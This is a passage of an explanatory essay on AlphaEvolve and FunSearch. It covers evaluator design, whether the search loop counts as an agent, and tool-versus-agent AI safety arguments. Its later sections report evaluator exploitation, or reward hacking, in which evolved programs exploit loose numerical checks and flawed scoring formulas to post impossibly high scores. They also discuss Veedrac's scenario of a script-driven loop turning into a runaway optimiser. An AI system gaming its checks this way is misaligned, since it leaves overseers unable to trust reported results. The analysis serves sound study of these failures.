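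DeepMind counts the fields in which AlphaEvolve has succeeded, while Davis and Frieder ask what share of problems it can address. Suppose there are ten fields with 1,000 problems each, and 20 problems in each field can be scored automatically. A method that handles all the scorable problems would work in every field but on only 2% of the problems. Nobody has measured the true share, which would depend heavily on how one counts problems.

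The disagreement also depends on what counts as rebuilding the system. If the evaluator counts as an input, like a question typed into a chatbot, the same framework can be used for genomics and logistics without changes. But if it counts as a component, part of the system has to be rebuilt for every new problem, and this is sometimes most of the work.

In June 2025, Davis saw "zero evidence and little reason to expect" that AlphaEvolve would be useful in science outside mathematics. The later genomics and quantum results count against this prediction, but they fit his description of the kind of task AlphaEvolve can handle, because they came from improving things that a computer can score, such as a model's error rate.

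### Three applications and their evaluators

Extending the method to a new field can require a theorem. In *Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures*, Nagda, Raghavan and Thakurta (2025) used AlphaEvolve to study how closely an efficient algorithm can approximate the best answer to a hard problem. One example was the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities, in the version where a detour through another city is never shorter than the direct route. They proved that getting within a factor of 111/110 of the shortest trip is NP-hard, where the previous result was 117/116. This means that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a trip less than about 0.91% longer than the shortest, up from 0.86%.

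This theorem covers networks of every size, so no evaluator can test them all. Nagda and colleagues avoided this problem by using gadgets, which are small networks that each stand for one equation in a problem already known to be hard to approximate. They wrote a proof that works for any gadget meeting a finite list of conditions, and AlphaEvolve searched for a good gadget. It could not optimise the constant in the theorem directly, so they gave it a substitute score and worked out the constant afterwards. One gadget had only 12 vertices and 20 edges, but checking it involved about 11! (40 million) constraints, which the evaluator had to check in roughly a second.

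Checking was harder still for the related problem of dividing a network into four groups so that as many edges as possible run between groups. The final gadget had 19 variables, and therefore on the order of 4¹⁹, or 275 billion, constraints. The researchers used AlphaEvolve to make the checking program 10,000 times faster. They inspected the new code and also checked the final gadgets by brute force, so that the theorems would not depend on the faster program.

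The share of problems that can be scored automatically is not fixed. A system that can only test examples can help establish a statement about networks of every size once somebody has proved that one small example is enough.

Speeding up encryption on Google's AI chips, called TPUs, required less theory and more testing. Fully homomorphic encryption lets a computer work on data without decrypting it, but it is very slow. Gorantala, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs*, used AlphaEvolve and 100 chips to make it faster. Within 24 hours, AlphaEvolve cut the time for bootstrapping, a key operation in one such scheme, from 10 milliseconds to 4.

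Gorantala and colleagues' evaluator encrypted random inputs, ran the candidate program on them, decrypted the output and compared it with the right answer. It also checked that the settings gave at least 128-bit security. It scored only the candidates that passed both checks, using their measured speed on a real chip. Passing these tests does not prove that a program is correct for every input, so a programmer reviews the best one before merging it into the library. The researchers say that automatically checking whether the old and new programs are equivalent is an unsolved research problem.

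Researchers who work with scientific images often know what a good result looks like but have no code that measures it. Two programs can also get similar scores but distort an image in very different ways, which a person would notice at once. In *CVEvolve*, a related system built at Argonne National Laboratory (Du, Yin and colleagues, 2026), the user describes the measure in words and a language model writes the evaluator. The system improved on the baseline methods in all four tasks, including aligning X-ray images and detecting peaks in diffraction patterns.

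A separate agent can then test each round's candidate on data that the main search never sees. These tests helped to identify programs that worked better on new data than later ones that had overfit the development data. CVEvolve is a different system from DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, so its results are evidence only about the general approach.

Getting an evaluator right can take far longer than the few hours of set-up typical in the second mathematics survey. Bäuerle and colleagues report that experts spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and the scoring that guided AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

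### Language models as judges

A language model can also do the scoring, which would extend the method to tasks such as ranking research proposals or judging whether an explanation is clear. In AlphaEvolve, these grades supplement the coded evaluator. Correctness still depends on running the code, so a mistaken grade for simplicity may deprive the user of an elegant program but cannot make an invalid program valid.

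The risk is greater when the model is the only judge, because the evaluator can then make the same kinds of errors it was supposed to catch. A long search makes this worse. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 candidates are good, and that a judge accepts 90% of good candidates and only 1% of bad ones. It will accept 9 good candidates and about 100 bad ones, so more than 90% of those it accepts will be bad. Novikov and colleagues compare AlphaEvolve with AI Co-Scientist, a Google system that writes both hypotheses and the criteria for judging them in ordinary language. They argue that scoring candidates with code largely avoids hallucinations and so lets evolution continue for many steps.

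An experiment with a logic puzzle shows how a model can misjudge even a correct answer. Georgiev and colleagues invented a puzzle in which a player may ask three guards a total of two yes-or-no questions before opening one of three doors, with prizes of $0, $100 and $110 behind them. One guard always tells the truth, one always lies, and one tells the truth only about the prize behind door A. AlphaEvolve soon found questions that guarantee $110 if the guards follow these rules.

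However, language models played the guards. Testing one program took 72 model calls, so the researchers used very cheap models, which often failed to follow questions of the form "If I were to ask you…, would you say yes?" The perfect strategy earned only $83 on average, but it would have earned the full amount if the guards had been played by a program that applied the rules exactly. Better models would presumably make fewer mistakes, but each evaluation would cost more, and a search needs thousands.

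Novikov and colleagues suggest combining the two kinds of judgement, with language models commenting on high-level ideas before code tests an implementation. CVEvolve combines them differently, by having a model write the evaluator. The model can still misunderstand what the user wants, but people can read the code and correct the mistake, whereas a model that grades every candidate can make a new mistake each time.

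### What restricts a run

Gemini can write about tax law, but in an AlphaEvolve run its answers matter only if they change the marked code and the evaluator scores the result well. The user therefore decides how broad the run is. Gorantala and colleagues chose their starting programs to give AlphaEvolve enough code to speed up without letting it change the security guarantees. The tools can narrow a run further. Gemini can write many programming languages, but Google Cloud's *Use AlphaEvolve* says that the add-ons for running AlphaEvolve from a coding assistant support only Python, and that Google has tested them on only one code location at a time.

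The model's broad knowledge is still useful within these limits. The largest single saving in the encryption work came from removing a conversion to 8-bit integers, which was unnecessary because the existing number format could hold the values from 0 to 255. Finding this saving took some understanding of both the encryption scheme and the chip.

Users may sometimes underestimate what the model learned in training. A team at Old Dominion University told Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius that AlphaEvolve had rediscovered a 1990s formula for death rates in old age "with no prior knowledge of that literature". The team may have left the formula out of the prompt, but Gemini's training data could well have included it.

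A weak model can limit the quality of the results, as the cheap model's failure on Nikodym sets showed, but the evaluator determines which task the search gets better at. Georgiev and colleagues saw this with a problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The task is to find the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can cover a 2,025 × 2,025 grid while leaving exactly one square uncovered in each row and column. An easy arrangement on an *n* × *n* grid uses 2n − 2 tiles, or 4,048 for this grid. If *n* is a perfect square, the minimum is n + 2√n − 3, which gives 2,112 tiles for 2,025 (45²).

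The researchers prompted AlphaEvolve for a program that works for every *n*, but the evaluator tested only perfect squares. AlphaEvolve found programs that are optimal for all perfect squares. When the researchers ran one of them on other sizes, it reached the minimum for some but not others.

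## Is the model, the loop or the whole system an agent?

Novikov and colleagues call AlphaEvolve a "coding agent" in the title of their white paper, and Davis replies that it is "in no sense an agent". For Davis, an agent is something that acts, such as a robot or a self-driving car. He also counts a website that sells shoes, because it charges the customer's card and arranges delivery. He says AlphaEvolve is no more an agent than a compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions. He also says "agent" had a fairly specific meaning in AI research from the early 1980s until companies turned it into a buzzword.

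The older usage was less uniform than that suggests. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel set out seven definitions from 1995 to 2024, and *The AI Agent Index* (2025), a catalogue of agentic systems, notes that none is widely accepted. In Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 textbook, an agent is anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors. AlphaEvolve meets this definition if its environment is the program database and the machines that run the candidates, but so does a compiler, which reads one file and writes another. Franklin and Graesser's definition (1997) separates the two by requiring an agent to act over time so as to affect what it senses later. AlphaEvolve does this by storing programs that it will sample again, while a compiler never reads its own output back. The definition also requires an agent to have "its own agenda", but AlphaEvolve's agenda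 comes from whoever wrote the evaluator.

The answer also depends on whether the question is about a single model call, the search loop running unattended, or the loop together with its users, who choose the problem, write the evaluator and decide what to do with the result.

### Reporting the best option or carrying it out

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed a test in 2012 in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a critique of a research group concerned with dangerous AI. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reprints the passage. His example is Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one for the driver to accept or ignore. Karnofsky describes tools and agents as programs that differ only in their second step:

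1. Calculate which action A would maximise a parameter P, given the data D.
2. A tool then describes A to the user, along with the alternatives. An agent carries out A.

By this test the search loop is a tool. P is the score, A is a program, and AlphaEvolve returns the best program it has found. But it has to run thousands of other programs to find that one. Karnofsky considers a similar objection, that an AI may need to act to collect data for its scores. He replies that a tool takes its data as fixed, or at most collects more through a small set of actions that people have approved in advance. Each evaluation adds to the loop's data, so the loop qualifies as a tool only through this exception. FunSearch's sandbox keeps the set of actions small. If candidate programs ran with a user's full permissions, one could delete files or send email during the calculation.

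The second step is also easy to change. In the discussion under Karnofsky's original post, a system administrator says he does this routinely. He writes something that answers a question, and once it does that reliably, he gives it the power to act with as little human input as possible. An engineer could likewise add a few lines of script to install AlphaEvolve's best program automatically every night. That would turn a tool into an agent without changing the search.

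Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the institute that Karnofsky was criticising, had argued that even an AI that only answers questions needs goals in order to decide how to think. The loop is a modest counterexample, because a sampling formula and a frozen model determine what it tries next, and the only goal in the code is the score. In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky redescribes Karnofsky's tool as a planning oracle that does not modify itself. FunSearch's controller doesn't modify itself either, but it doesn't plan. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* lists further worries about oracles, including that they might manipulate users into asking easy questions. That would not raise a FunSearch run's scores, because no score depends on what the user asks next.

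### Treating the loop as if it wanted something

Karnofsky calls it a category error to describe a tool as "wanting" anything. The philosopher Daniel Dennett was more permissive. His *Intentional Systems* (1971) introduces the term "intentional system" for a system whose behaviour people can at least sometimes explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. Stephen Stich notes in *Collected Papers, Volume 1* that Dennett's recurrent example is a chess-playing computer. A person can try to predict its next move from its physics, from its program, or from the assumption that it wants to win and knows the rules. Dennett called the third method the intentional stance, and it is usually the only practical one against a strong chess program.

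The intentional stance works fairly well for the search loop. Someone who assumes that the loop "wants" a higher score will correctly expect the programs to drift towards whatever the evaluator rewards. In the tiling problem from the mathematics olympiad, they would predict programs that are optimal for perfect squares, the only sizes the evaluator tested. They would predict the wrong outcome if they assumed that AlphaEvolve wanted to solve the problem it was given. But the loop is simple enough that one can make the same correct prediction from its code, which also explains details such as FunSearch's resets every four hours. The stance therefore saves very little calculation here, compared with the enormous amount it saves in chess.

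Treating AlphaEvolve's model as an agent arguably helps predict what a single call will produce. Nobody can predict an edit from the model's billions of weights, but a reader can guess what kind of edit it will make by imagining a competent programmer who has read the prompt and wants to improve the code. In the white paper's image-classifier example, the model's output even includes reasons such a programmer might give, such as that a larger network can learn more complex features.

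In *True Believers*, Dennett contrasts the view that having a belief is an objective internal matter, like having a virus, with the view that it is more like having style or talent. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* applies his approach to AI safety and recommends asking how much sense it makes to treat a given system as an agent, instead of arguing about whether systems will "be agents". This is sensible advice, but the answer then depends partly on the observer. An engineer who knows the code has less use for the intentional stance than a customer who sees only the scores.

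### Selection and control

Demski (2019), in *Selection vs Control*, distinguishes two kinds of optimisation. A selection process can try any option, get feedback on it and discard it, and only the final output matters. Demski's standard example is simulated annealing, a search method that repeatedly alters a candidate solution and usually keeps the improvements. A control process gets only one path through the world. A heat-seeking missile, for example, has to steer with the information it has, and each turn affects which turns remain possible.

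The search loop is almost purely selection, since trying a bad program uses computing time but doesn't make later programs worse. FunSearch's bin-packing rule, however, is a controller, because once it puts an item in a bin, the item stays there and the space can't be reused. FunSearch therefore used selection to design a controller, which Demski describes as a very common arrangement.

A single model call is closer to control than it may seem, because the model cannot run its program and try again within the call, so its one answer has to be good. Demski says that a clever search needs "controller-style smarts" to choose what to evaluate next, and needs more of them as evaluation takes more time or compute. A search could try everything if evaluation took none, and could not select at all if evaluation took an infinite amount. AlphaEvolve uses far fewer samples than FunSearch and its evaluations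 take more time and compute, so more of its success must come from choosing good candidates. This fits the finding that stronger models help AlphaEvolve but did not help FunSearch.

Demski distinguishes control from agency. His examples run from bottle caps through thermostats, plants and guided missiles to chess programs, and he suspects that things become agent-like somewhere before the end of that list. A chess program is a controller with a search inside it, since it examines many moves and then plays one. AlphaEvolve is the reverse, a search with something like a controller inside. Demski says he is still somewhat confused about the distinction between search and control, and suggests that it may separate ways of analysing a system more than kinds of system. Viewed from outside, a whole AlphaEvolve run also delivers one result, which then succeeds or fails in use.

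### Would it act differently if its actions had different effects?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) counts a system as an agent if it would change its policy (its rule for choosing actions) if its actions had different effects. This test does not depend on whether an observer finds it convenient to call the system an agent. A rock that happens to block a pipe is not an agent by this test, because it wouldn't change shape if the pipe were wider.

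Their example is a mouse that starts in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so it ends up where it intended with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9. The chances of getting the cheese are

going right: pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.70
going left: p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q = 0.30

If the experimenter changes q to 0.1, the two figures swap, and the mouse will start going left if it can learn of the change, for instance over repeated trials. Kenton and colleagues also check that the mouse changes its behaviour in order to get the cheese. If its choice no longer affected where it ended up, moving the cheese should not change that choice. If it did, the mouse would be responding to the cheese for some other reason.

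In the search loop, the candidate program corresponds to the mouse's choice and the evaluator determines what that choice earns. Suppose the database contains two kinds of program, A and B, and each prompt shows the model one example. The chance that the next program is *y* is

P(y) = Σₓ P_E(x) × p_θ(y | x)

where P_E(x) is the chance of drawing example *x* under evaluator E, and p_θ(y | x) is the chance that a model with weights θ writes *y* after seeing *x*. Say the evaluator gives A 10 points and B 8. With FunSearch's sampling formula and a temperature of 1, the loop draws A 88% of the time. If the model writes a program of the same kind as its example 80% of the time, 73% of new programs will be of kind A. Now start again with an evaluator that gives A 8 points and B 10. The loop draws A only 12% of the time, and the share of new programs of kind A falls to 27%.

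The weights θ are the same in both cases. Only P_E has changed, and it belongs to the database and the sampling rule, so the adaptation is in the loop. The gap grows as more programs enter the database. The loop also passes the check on reasons, because if every program earned the same score regardless of what it did, raising that score from 5 to 10 would not change the sampling probabilities.

FunSearch's bin-packing experiments come close to a real version of this test. The same method and the same frozen model produced one packing rule for evenly spread item sizes and a different one for bell-shaped sizes. But if someone replaced the evaluator in the middle of a run, the database would still contain the old scores. Unless the controller evaluated the old programs again, it would keep selecting those that scored well under the old evaluator, and the search might adapt slowly or not at all.

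Kenton and colleagues reach a matching conclusion about reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward. They count the training process as an agent, but generally not the policy it produces, which no longer adapts once training ends. Likewise, they don't count a thermostat as an agent on its own, only together with its designers. If someone rewired the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would carry on as before, but designers who knew of the change would have built it differently. Davis counts the thermostat as an agent but not AlphaEvolve, while under Kenton and colleagues' test AlphaEvolve's search loop is an agent and the thermostat is not. They disagree because Davis asks whether a system's actions reach the world, and Kenton and colleagues ask whether it would act differently if its actions had different consequences.

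The causal test also depends on the observer, because its result can change with the variables one chooses to model. Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with actor-critic learning, in which an actor chooses actions and a critic predicts how much reward each will bring. A detailed model contains two agents, a critic that aims to predict accurately and an actor that aims to choose the actions the critic rates highly. A coarser model contains one agent seeking reward. A third model looks reasonable but doesn't treat the actor as an agent, so the system wrongly appears to have no incentive to influence the world. Someone who examined only AlphaEvolve's frozen language model could similarly conclude, wrongly, that nothing in the system adapts.

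### What feedback in the prompt changes

The calculation above treats the model as a fixed source of variations. That is nearly right for FunSearch, whose prompt shows two functions in order of score but omits their scores. AlphaEvolve's prompt usually includes the scores.

A change of evaluator can therefore affect the model's proposals directly. If the user starts rewarding speed instead of accuracy, the next prompt will contain running times, and the model will probably propose faster code before selection has had any effect. In the formula, p_θ(y | x) becomes p_θ(y | x, f), where *f* is the feedback. The weights are still frozen, but they determine how the model responds to any *f*.

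Kenton and colleagues classify humans as agents partly because a person who is told in ordinary language that an action now has different consequences will behave differently. A language model can respond to the same sentence, which weakens the conclusion that a frozen model does not adapt. The AlphaEvolve white paper's ablations give some evidence that what the model is told matters, since removing the problem-specific context from the prompt lowered performance on both tasks tested.

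The check on reasons is harder to pass. One could tell the model that the controller will discard its answer, then see whether its proposals still change with the scoring rule. If they do, the model is responding to the task description, as it was trained to, and not to what its answer will bring about. I would be surprised if a model stopped adapting, but the experiment would be easy to run. A single AlphaEvolve call meets the main condition of the test to some extent, but we won't know whether it passes the check on reasons until someone runs that experiment.

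### Degrees of agency

Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, do not draw a line between agents and everything else. They list four characteristics that tend to increase a system's agency, especially in combination:

- Underspecification: it can reach a goal without instructions on how to do so.
- Directness of impact: its actions affect the world without a human in between.
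- Goal-directedness: it behaves as if designed to achieve a particular measurable objective.
- Long-term planning: it makes decisions that depend on one another over time, or predicts far ahead.

The search loop scores high on underspecification because, as Novikov and colleagues put it, the human defines "What?" and AlphaEvolve works out "How?". The loop scores as high as possible on goal-directedness because its objective is a number that a program computes. Its direct impact is low because it acts in a test environment.

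Whether the loop plans depends on how planning is defined. Each generation of programs builds on the last, so the loop makes decisions that depend on one another over time, as Chan and colleagues require. *The AI Agent Index* adopts the same four characteristics but describes planning more narrowly, as reasoning about a problem, constructing a plan and carrying it out step by step. The loop has no such plan. It can't accept a worse program as a step towards a better one ten generations later, although keeping varied programs sometimes has a similar effect.

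Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do not score AlphaEvolve, but one can apply their level descriptions to a single run. The loop runs mostly on its own but relies on a person for critical decisions, such as the choice of evaluator (autonomy level 3). It has a limited effect on a contained environment (efficacy level 1), pursues one goal through a complex sequence of steps (goal complexity level 2) and works on one task (generality level 1). These are the same scores they give AlphaGo. If engineers put the result into use, efficacy rises to 2 or 3, because the system then influences the outside world through people. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel stress that such profiles change with the tools and environment around a model, even if the model stays the same.

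### The verdicts side by side

| Test | Single model call | Search loop | Loop with its users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davis: does it act on the world? | No. It returns text. | No. It runs programs only to score them. | Yes. People put the programs to use. |
| Karnofsky: tool or agent? | Tool. It proposes an edit. | Tool, provided the sandbox holds. It hands over the best program. | Agent. Somebody carries out the chosen option. |
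| Dennett: does it help to ascribe beliefs and desires? | Often. Imagining a programmer helps to predict the edit. | A little. The code supports most of the same predictions. | Yes. People have beliefs and desires. |
| Demski: selection or control? | Mostly control. It has one attempt per call. | Selection. It can discard any candidate. | Control, once a program is in use and its effects are real. |
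| Kenton and colleagues: does it adapt to changed consequences? | In FunSearch, hardly. In AlphaEvolve, partly, through feedback in the prompt. | Yes. A new evaluator leads to different programs. | Yes. Users also rewrite the evaluator when results disappoint. |
| Chan and colleagues: how agentic? | Slightly. It chooses how to improve the code but has no direct impact. | Moderately. It is strongly goal-directed, with little direct impact. | Unclear. The scale measures independence from people, who are now part of the system. |
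| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel: what profile? | Broad, with little autonomy. It does one task when the controller calls it. | Like AlphaGo. It works alone on one contained task. | Unclear. Nobody is left outside to direct it. |

The right-hand column is the least informative, because any system that includes people will contain agents. It matters mainly for responsibility, and Chan and colleagues insist that calling a system agentic does not shift responsibility away from the humans behind it. DeepMind and Davis disagree about the middle column. "Agent" is a fair description there if it means a system that adapts its output to a goal, but it is misleading if it suggests that AlphaEvolve does things in the world by itself.

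### Optimisation without an agent in any part

Veedrac (2022) argues in *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* that looking for an agent may miss the danger. The essay is a thought experiment about a very capable language model with no desires, no memory between calls and no plans. A user asks it for the best way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, and its answer is to buy them online. When the user asks for a better way, the model outputs a short script that prompts the same model for a list of ideas, prompts it again for code to implement each one, and runs all the code.

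The user in the story does not run the script, but Veedrac imagines what might have happened otherwise. Some of the calls detect that the effort is badly coordinated and write programs to fix this. One branch starts to record its results in a database, does better than the others and shuts them down. The result is a system that optimises ruthlessly for paperclips, and it has evolved "around the model", not inside it. The model wrote the script only because scripts of that kind work. Veedrac concludes that the danger comes from being extremely good at general tasks, which makes dangerous options available. An agent merely uses those options, and it need not be clever, because it only has to "pump the optimality machine".

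FunSearch and AlphaEvolve closely resemble the setup in the story. Both use a short, unintelligent program that repeatedly calls a frozen model, runs the code the model writes and records the results in a database. Near the start of the story, the user feels safe partly because nothing allows the model's discoveries to accumulate. In FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, the program database allows this. The two systems therefore support one part of Veedrac's argument, that a loop can reach results nobody planned, although neither the model nor the controller pursues them as an agent would.

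The rest of the argument applies less well to FunSearch and AlphaEvolve. Veedrac's script runs on a networked machine and executes whatever the model writes, and the resulting programs can rebuild the script that launched them. In AlphaEvolve the controller lies outside the code that evolves, so a candidate can change a matrix algorithm but not the loop that tests it. The goal "get paperclips" can be pursued by acting on anything in the world, whereas the score for a cap set only counts vectors in a list. Even a perfect list would be harmless, however many model calls were used to find it. Optimisation becomes more worrying as the objective gets broader or the output gains more influence, for example when the evolved program will schedule jobs in a data centre.

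Veedrac also relies on the user as a safeguard, pointing out that it is easy not to run a script when nothing is trying to persuade you to. AlphaEvolve's users have that choice only for the final program. The loop runs every candidate before anyone has read it, so during the search the sandbox has to provide the protection that a cautious user otherwise would.

A commenter on the Alignment Forum's copy of *Optimality is the tiger and agents are its teeth* objects that agency and optimisation power are not independent on any reasonable definition. The causal test partly supports this objection. The loop passes the test because it optimises, so the loop as a whole is an agent in that sense even if none of its parts is. Veedrac concedes that the structure around the model "could be considered an agent". The essay is still useful as a warning against checking the parts one by one. Its much stronger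 claim, that all sufficiently capable models will end up killing people through agents, rests only on the essay's story, and nothing in the record of FunSearch or AlphaEvolve supports it.

### Can an evolved program be an agent?

The loop might also produce an agent. Most of its outputs are not agents, since a set of 512 vectors or a method for multiplying matrices does not respond to anything. The programs from AlphaEvolve's search mode are harder to classify. Demski quotes a definition from the literature on learned optimisation, in which an optimiser is a system that searches internally for options that score high on an objective it represents explicitly. A program that spends 1,000 seconds looking for better sphere arrangements fits that definition well, but it acts only on its own list of points.

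Programs that make decisions when they run are better candidates for agents. The bin-packing rule observes an item and chooses a bin. Novikov and colleagues also mention earlier work that used language models and evolution to discover policies for simulated robots. Chan and colleagues would probably see little agency in the bin-packing rule. They say that many factory robots are highly autonomous but lack agency, because they work only within the factory and affect only the product they are making.

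Whether an evolved game-playing program is an agent would depend on how it chooses its moves. Suppose two players take turns removing one or two counters from a pile, and whoever takes the last counter wins. One evolved program might follow a fixed rule of always leaving a multiple of three. Another might receive the winning condition as an input and examine every possible continuation before it moves. With five counters left, both take two and leave three. Both play perfectly, so the evaluator gives them the same score.

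If the game is changed so that whoever takes the last counter loses, the fixed rule still leaves three. The opponent takes two, and the program using the fixed rule has to take the last counter and loses. The searching program is given the new condition, calculates that it should leave four, and wins. By Kenton and colleagues' test, the searching program is an agent by itself. The fixed rule, like the thermostat, passes only when considered together with the loop that created it.

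Some formal accounts don't refer to a program's origin. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) examines whether one can consistently interpret a machine's internal states as beliefs in a decision problem with incomplete information. By this approach, two identical programs get the same verdict even if evolutionary search produced one and a person wrote the other.

The evaluator in the counter game gives the two programs the same score, so which one survives would depend on other pressures. The fixed rule is shorter and faster, and FunSearch's preference for short programs would favour it. In chess, by contrast, no known short rule plays well, and as Demski notes, the best known way to build a powerful controller is to put a search inside it. The harder the game, the more likely a successful evolved policy would have to look ahead, and the more likely it would count as an agent if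 it could also take in a change of rules.

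## What goes wrong when the score differs from what the user wants?

In the counter game, the evaluator gives a fixed rule and a program that looks ahead the same score, so the search cannot favour the one that would cope with a change of rules. The problem is worse when the higher score goes to a program that does not do the job at all. This is evaluator exploitation, where a candidate scores highly by using a flaw in the evaluator instead of doing what the user wanted. People who train models by trial and reward call it reward hacking, and NIST, the US standards agency, describes it as models converging on unintended solutions that earn a high reward. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* treats it as a central failure mode of systems that repeatedly optimise code. Performance on the real objective can even get worse while the score on an easily computed substitute improves.

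### Bostrom's argument about search

In chapter 10 of *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that building AI as a mere tool, which searches for solutions and has no will of its own, does not remove the danger. The criterion the user gives the search captures only part of what the user cares about. A powerful search looks through a huge space for anything that meets the criterion, and may return something the user never imagined and would not want. This doesn't require intentions, so the argument holds whether or not the loop is an agent. Having the machine only report its solution doesn't help much, because if the user then builds the device or follows the plan, the outcome is the same as if the machine had acted by itself.

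In one of Bostrom's examples, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used evolution to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular wave. Their hardware had no capacitor, which oscillators normally need. The search still found a circuit with the right output, but it was a radio receiver. The tracks on the circuit board acted as an aerial that picked up signals from computers in the laboratory, and the circuit amplified them. The evaluator measured only the output, not its source.

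The radio supports the claim that search finds unintended solutions, but it was useless rather than harmful. For such a solution to be harmful, Bostrom's argument requires a search over plans or devices with large effects, and a user who applies the result without understanding it. FunSearch's cap set run does not meet the first condition, because its candidates can only reorder vectors.

### Why more search finds more faults

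Suppose that a share *q* of all candidates happens to exploit some flaw. Among N independent candidates,

chance of at least one exploit = 1 − (1 − q)^N

If *q* is 1 in 100,000, the chance is about 1% after 1,000 candidates, 63% after 100,000 and more than 99.99% after a million. A FunSearch experiment uses roughly a million samples. AlphaEvolve needs only thousands, but in search mode each of its programs can score millions of objects with the same function.

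Evolutionary search makes this worse because later candidates build on earlier ones. The first program to exploit a flaw in the scoring enters the database with a high score and becomes an example for later programs, so the exploit can spread through the population. Valid programs also improve by less as they approach the best score they can legitimately reach, while a program that exploits a flaw can exceed that limit. Late in a long run, exploiting the flaw may be the only way left to raise the score.

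A stronger search also finds good solutions sooner. It is dangerous only if the score has a flaw it can exploit, and a score that counts the vectors in a valid cap set is unlikely to have one.

### An overlap of 0.001

Suppose a user wants to fit nine equal circles, as large as possible, into a square with sides of length 1. The best arrangement has three rows of three, with a radius of 1/6, or about 0.16667. Because computers round decimals, circles that just touch can appear to overlap slightly, so the user writes an evaluator that accepts overlaps of up to 0.001.

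A program can now submit nine circles of radius 0.167, with centres at 0.167, 0.5 and 0.833 in each direction. Neighbouring centres are 0.333 apart, but they must be 0.334 apart for the circles not to overlap. The overlap is only 0.001, so the evaluator accepts the packing and scores it above the best possible valid one. Each radius is only 0.2% larger, but over nine circles that adds 0.003 to the total radius, 25 times the difference between ShinkaEvolve's and AlphaEvolve's totals for 26 circles.

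Exact arithmetic removes the reward. If the evaluator stores all numbers as fractions, it can require that

(distance between centres)² ≥ (2 × radius)²

with no tolerance. In thousandths, the left side is 333² = 110,889 and the right side is 334² = 111,556, so the packing fails. The true optimum passes, because 1/3 is exactly twice 1/6. If fractions are too slow, the evaluator can keep its tolerance but subtract half of it from every radius before scoring. The radius of 0.167 then counts as 0.1665, which is valid and scores below 1/6.

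For packing cubes, hexagons and other shapes, Georgiev and colleagues let the shapes overlap during the search but applied a penalty chosen so that no locally optimal arrangement could contain an overlap. In the nine-circle example, raising the radius by 0.001 adds 0.003 of overlap to each of the twelve neighbouring pairs, or 0.036 in all. Any penalty above 1/36 per unit of overlap would therefore lower the score by more than the larger radius raises it.

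### Loose checks in AlphaEvolve's mathematics

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* describes a "cheating phenomenon" that appeared in the first problem its authors tried. The task was to find a function that keeps a large overlap with a copy of itself as the copy slides along. AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and the evaluator estimated the overlap by numerical integration, which samples a function at a limited number of points. AlphaEvolve always ended up with a highly irregular function that exploited the sampling and got an impossibly high score. The authors say they would now allow only step functions with fixed step sizes, which they used to improve the known bounds on several similar problems.

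In another case, the error was in the evaluator's scoring formula rather than its arithmetic. The problem is to find how few triangles a large network can contain, given its share of all possible edges. AlphaEvolve supplied 100 networks, each giving one point on a graph of triangles against edges. The evaluator joined the points with straight lines and gave better scores for a smaller area underneath. But the true curve bulges upwards in places, so a straight line between two points on it can pass below it. For example, a network with half of all possible edges need not contain any triangles, and one with two thirds must contain at least 2/9 of the possible triangles. Halfway between these points, the straight line gives 0.111, but the true minimum is about 0.119. AlphaEvolve placed its points to cut off as much of the bulges as it could, and its score beat the proven optimum.

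The repair relied on a proof that adding edges never lowers the minimum and raises it by at most three times the added share. The new score uses a flat line running left from each point and a line running right that rises three units for every unit across, and it counts the area below all of these lines. With only the two networks above, the score uses a value of 0.222 halfway between them, which is too high. AlphaEvolve can lower that value only by supplying a real network closer to that point. With this score, the search converged to the correct curve.

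Other repairs had drawbacks. A computer needs unlimited precision to decide whether a point lies exactly on a line, so the researchers allowed only points with whole-number coordinates and lines with rational slopes and intercepts. That made the check exact, but the search can no longer find arrangements of points and lines that don't fit on such a grid. For the uncertainty constant, the researchers compared two evaluators, a fast one that rounded and a slower one that used fractions. In a problem about infinitely long cylinders that all touch one another, they required the contacts to lie inside a cube with sides of length 100, because the search could otherwise have exploited rounding errors by using nearly parallel cylinders.

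One problem was to find the largest solid that can pass through a corridor with two turns in different planes. Standard geometry software accumulated errors over thousands of steps, so the researchers wrote a more careful check. It guarantees that AlphaEvolve's solid has a volume of at least 1.81, and their best estimate is 1.84. They put the two earlier candidates at 1.74 and 1.77, so the new solid is probably larger even if its volume is only 1.81. Some other results still lack such a guarantee. AlphaEvolve found record-small sets of points on a sphere for which the average of any polynomial up to a given degree matches its average over the whole sphere, but the evaluator accepted any set with an error below 0.00000001. The researchers call these sets high-precision candidates and leave the proof for later.

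### The AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI, which later released ShinkaEvolve, announced the AI CUDA Engineer. It used language models to turn machine-learning code written with the PyTorch library into kernels, small programs that run directly on Nvidia's chips. It then used evolutionary search to make the kernels faster. Sakana claimed speed-ups of 10 to 100 times, according to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025).

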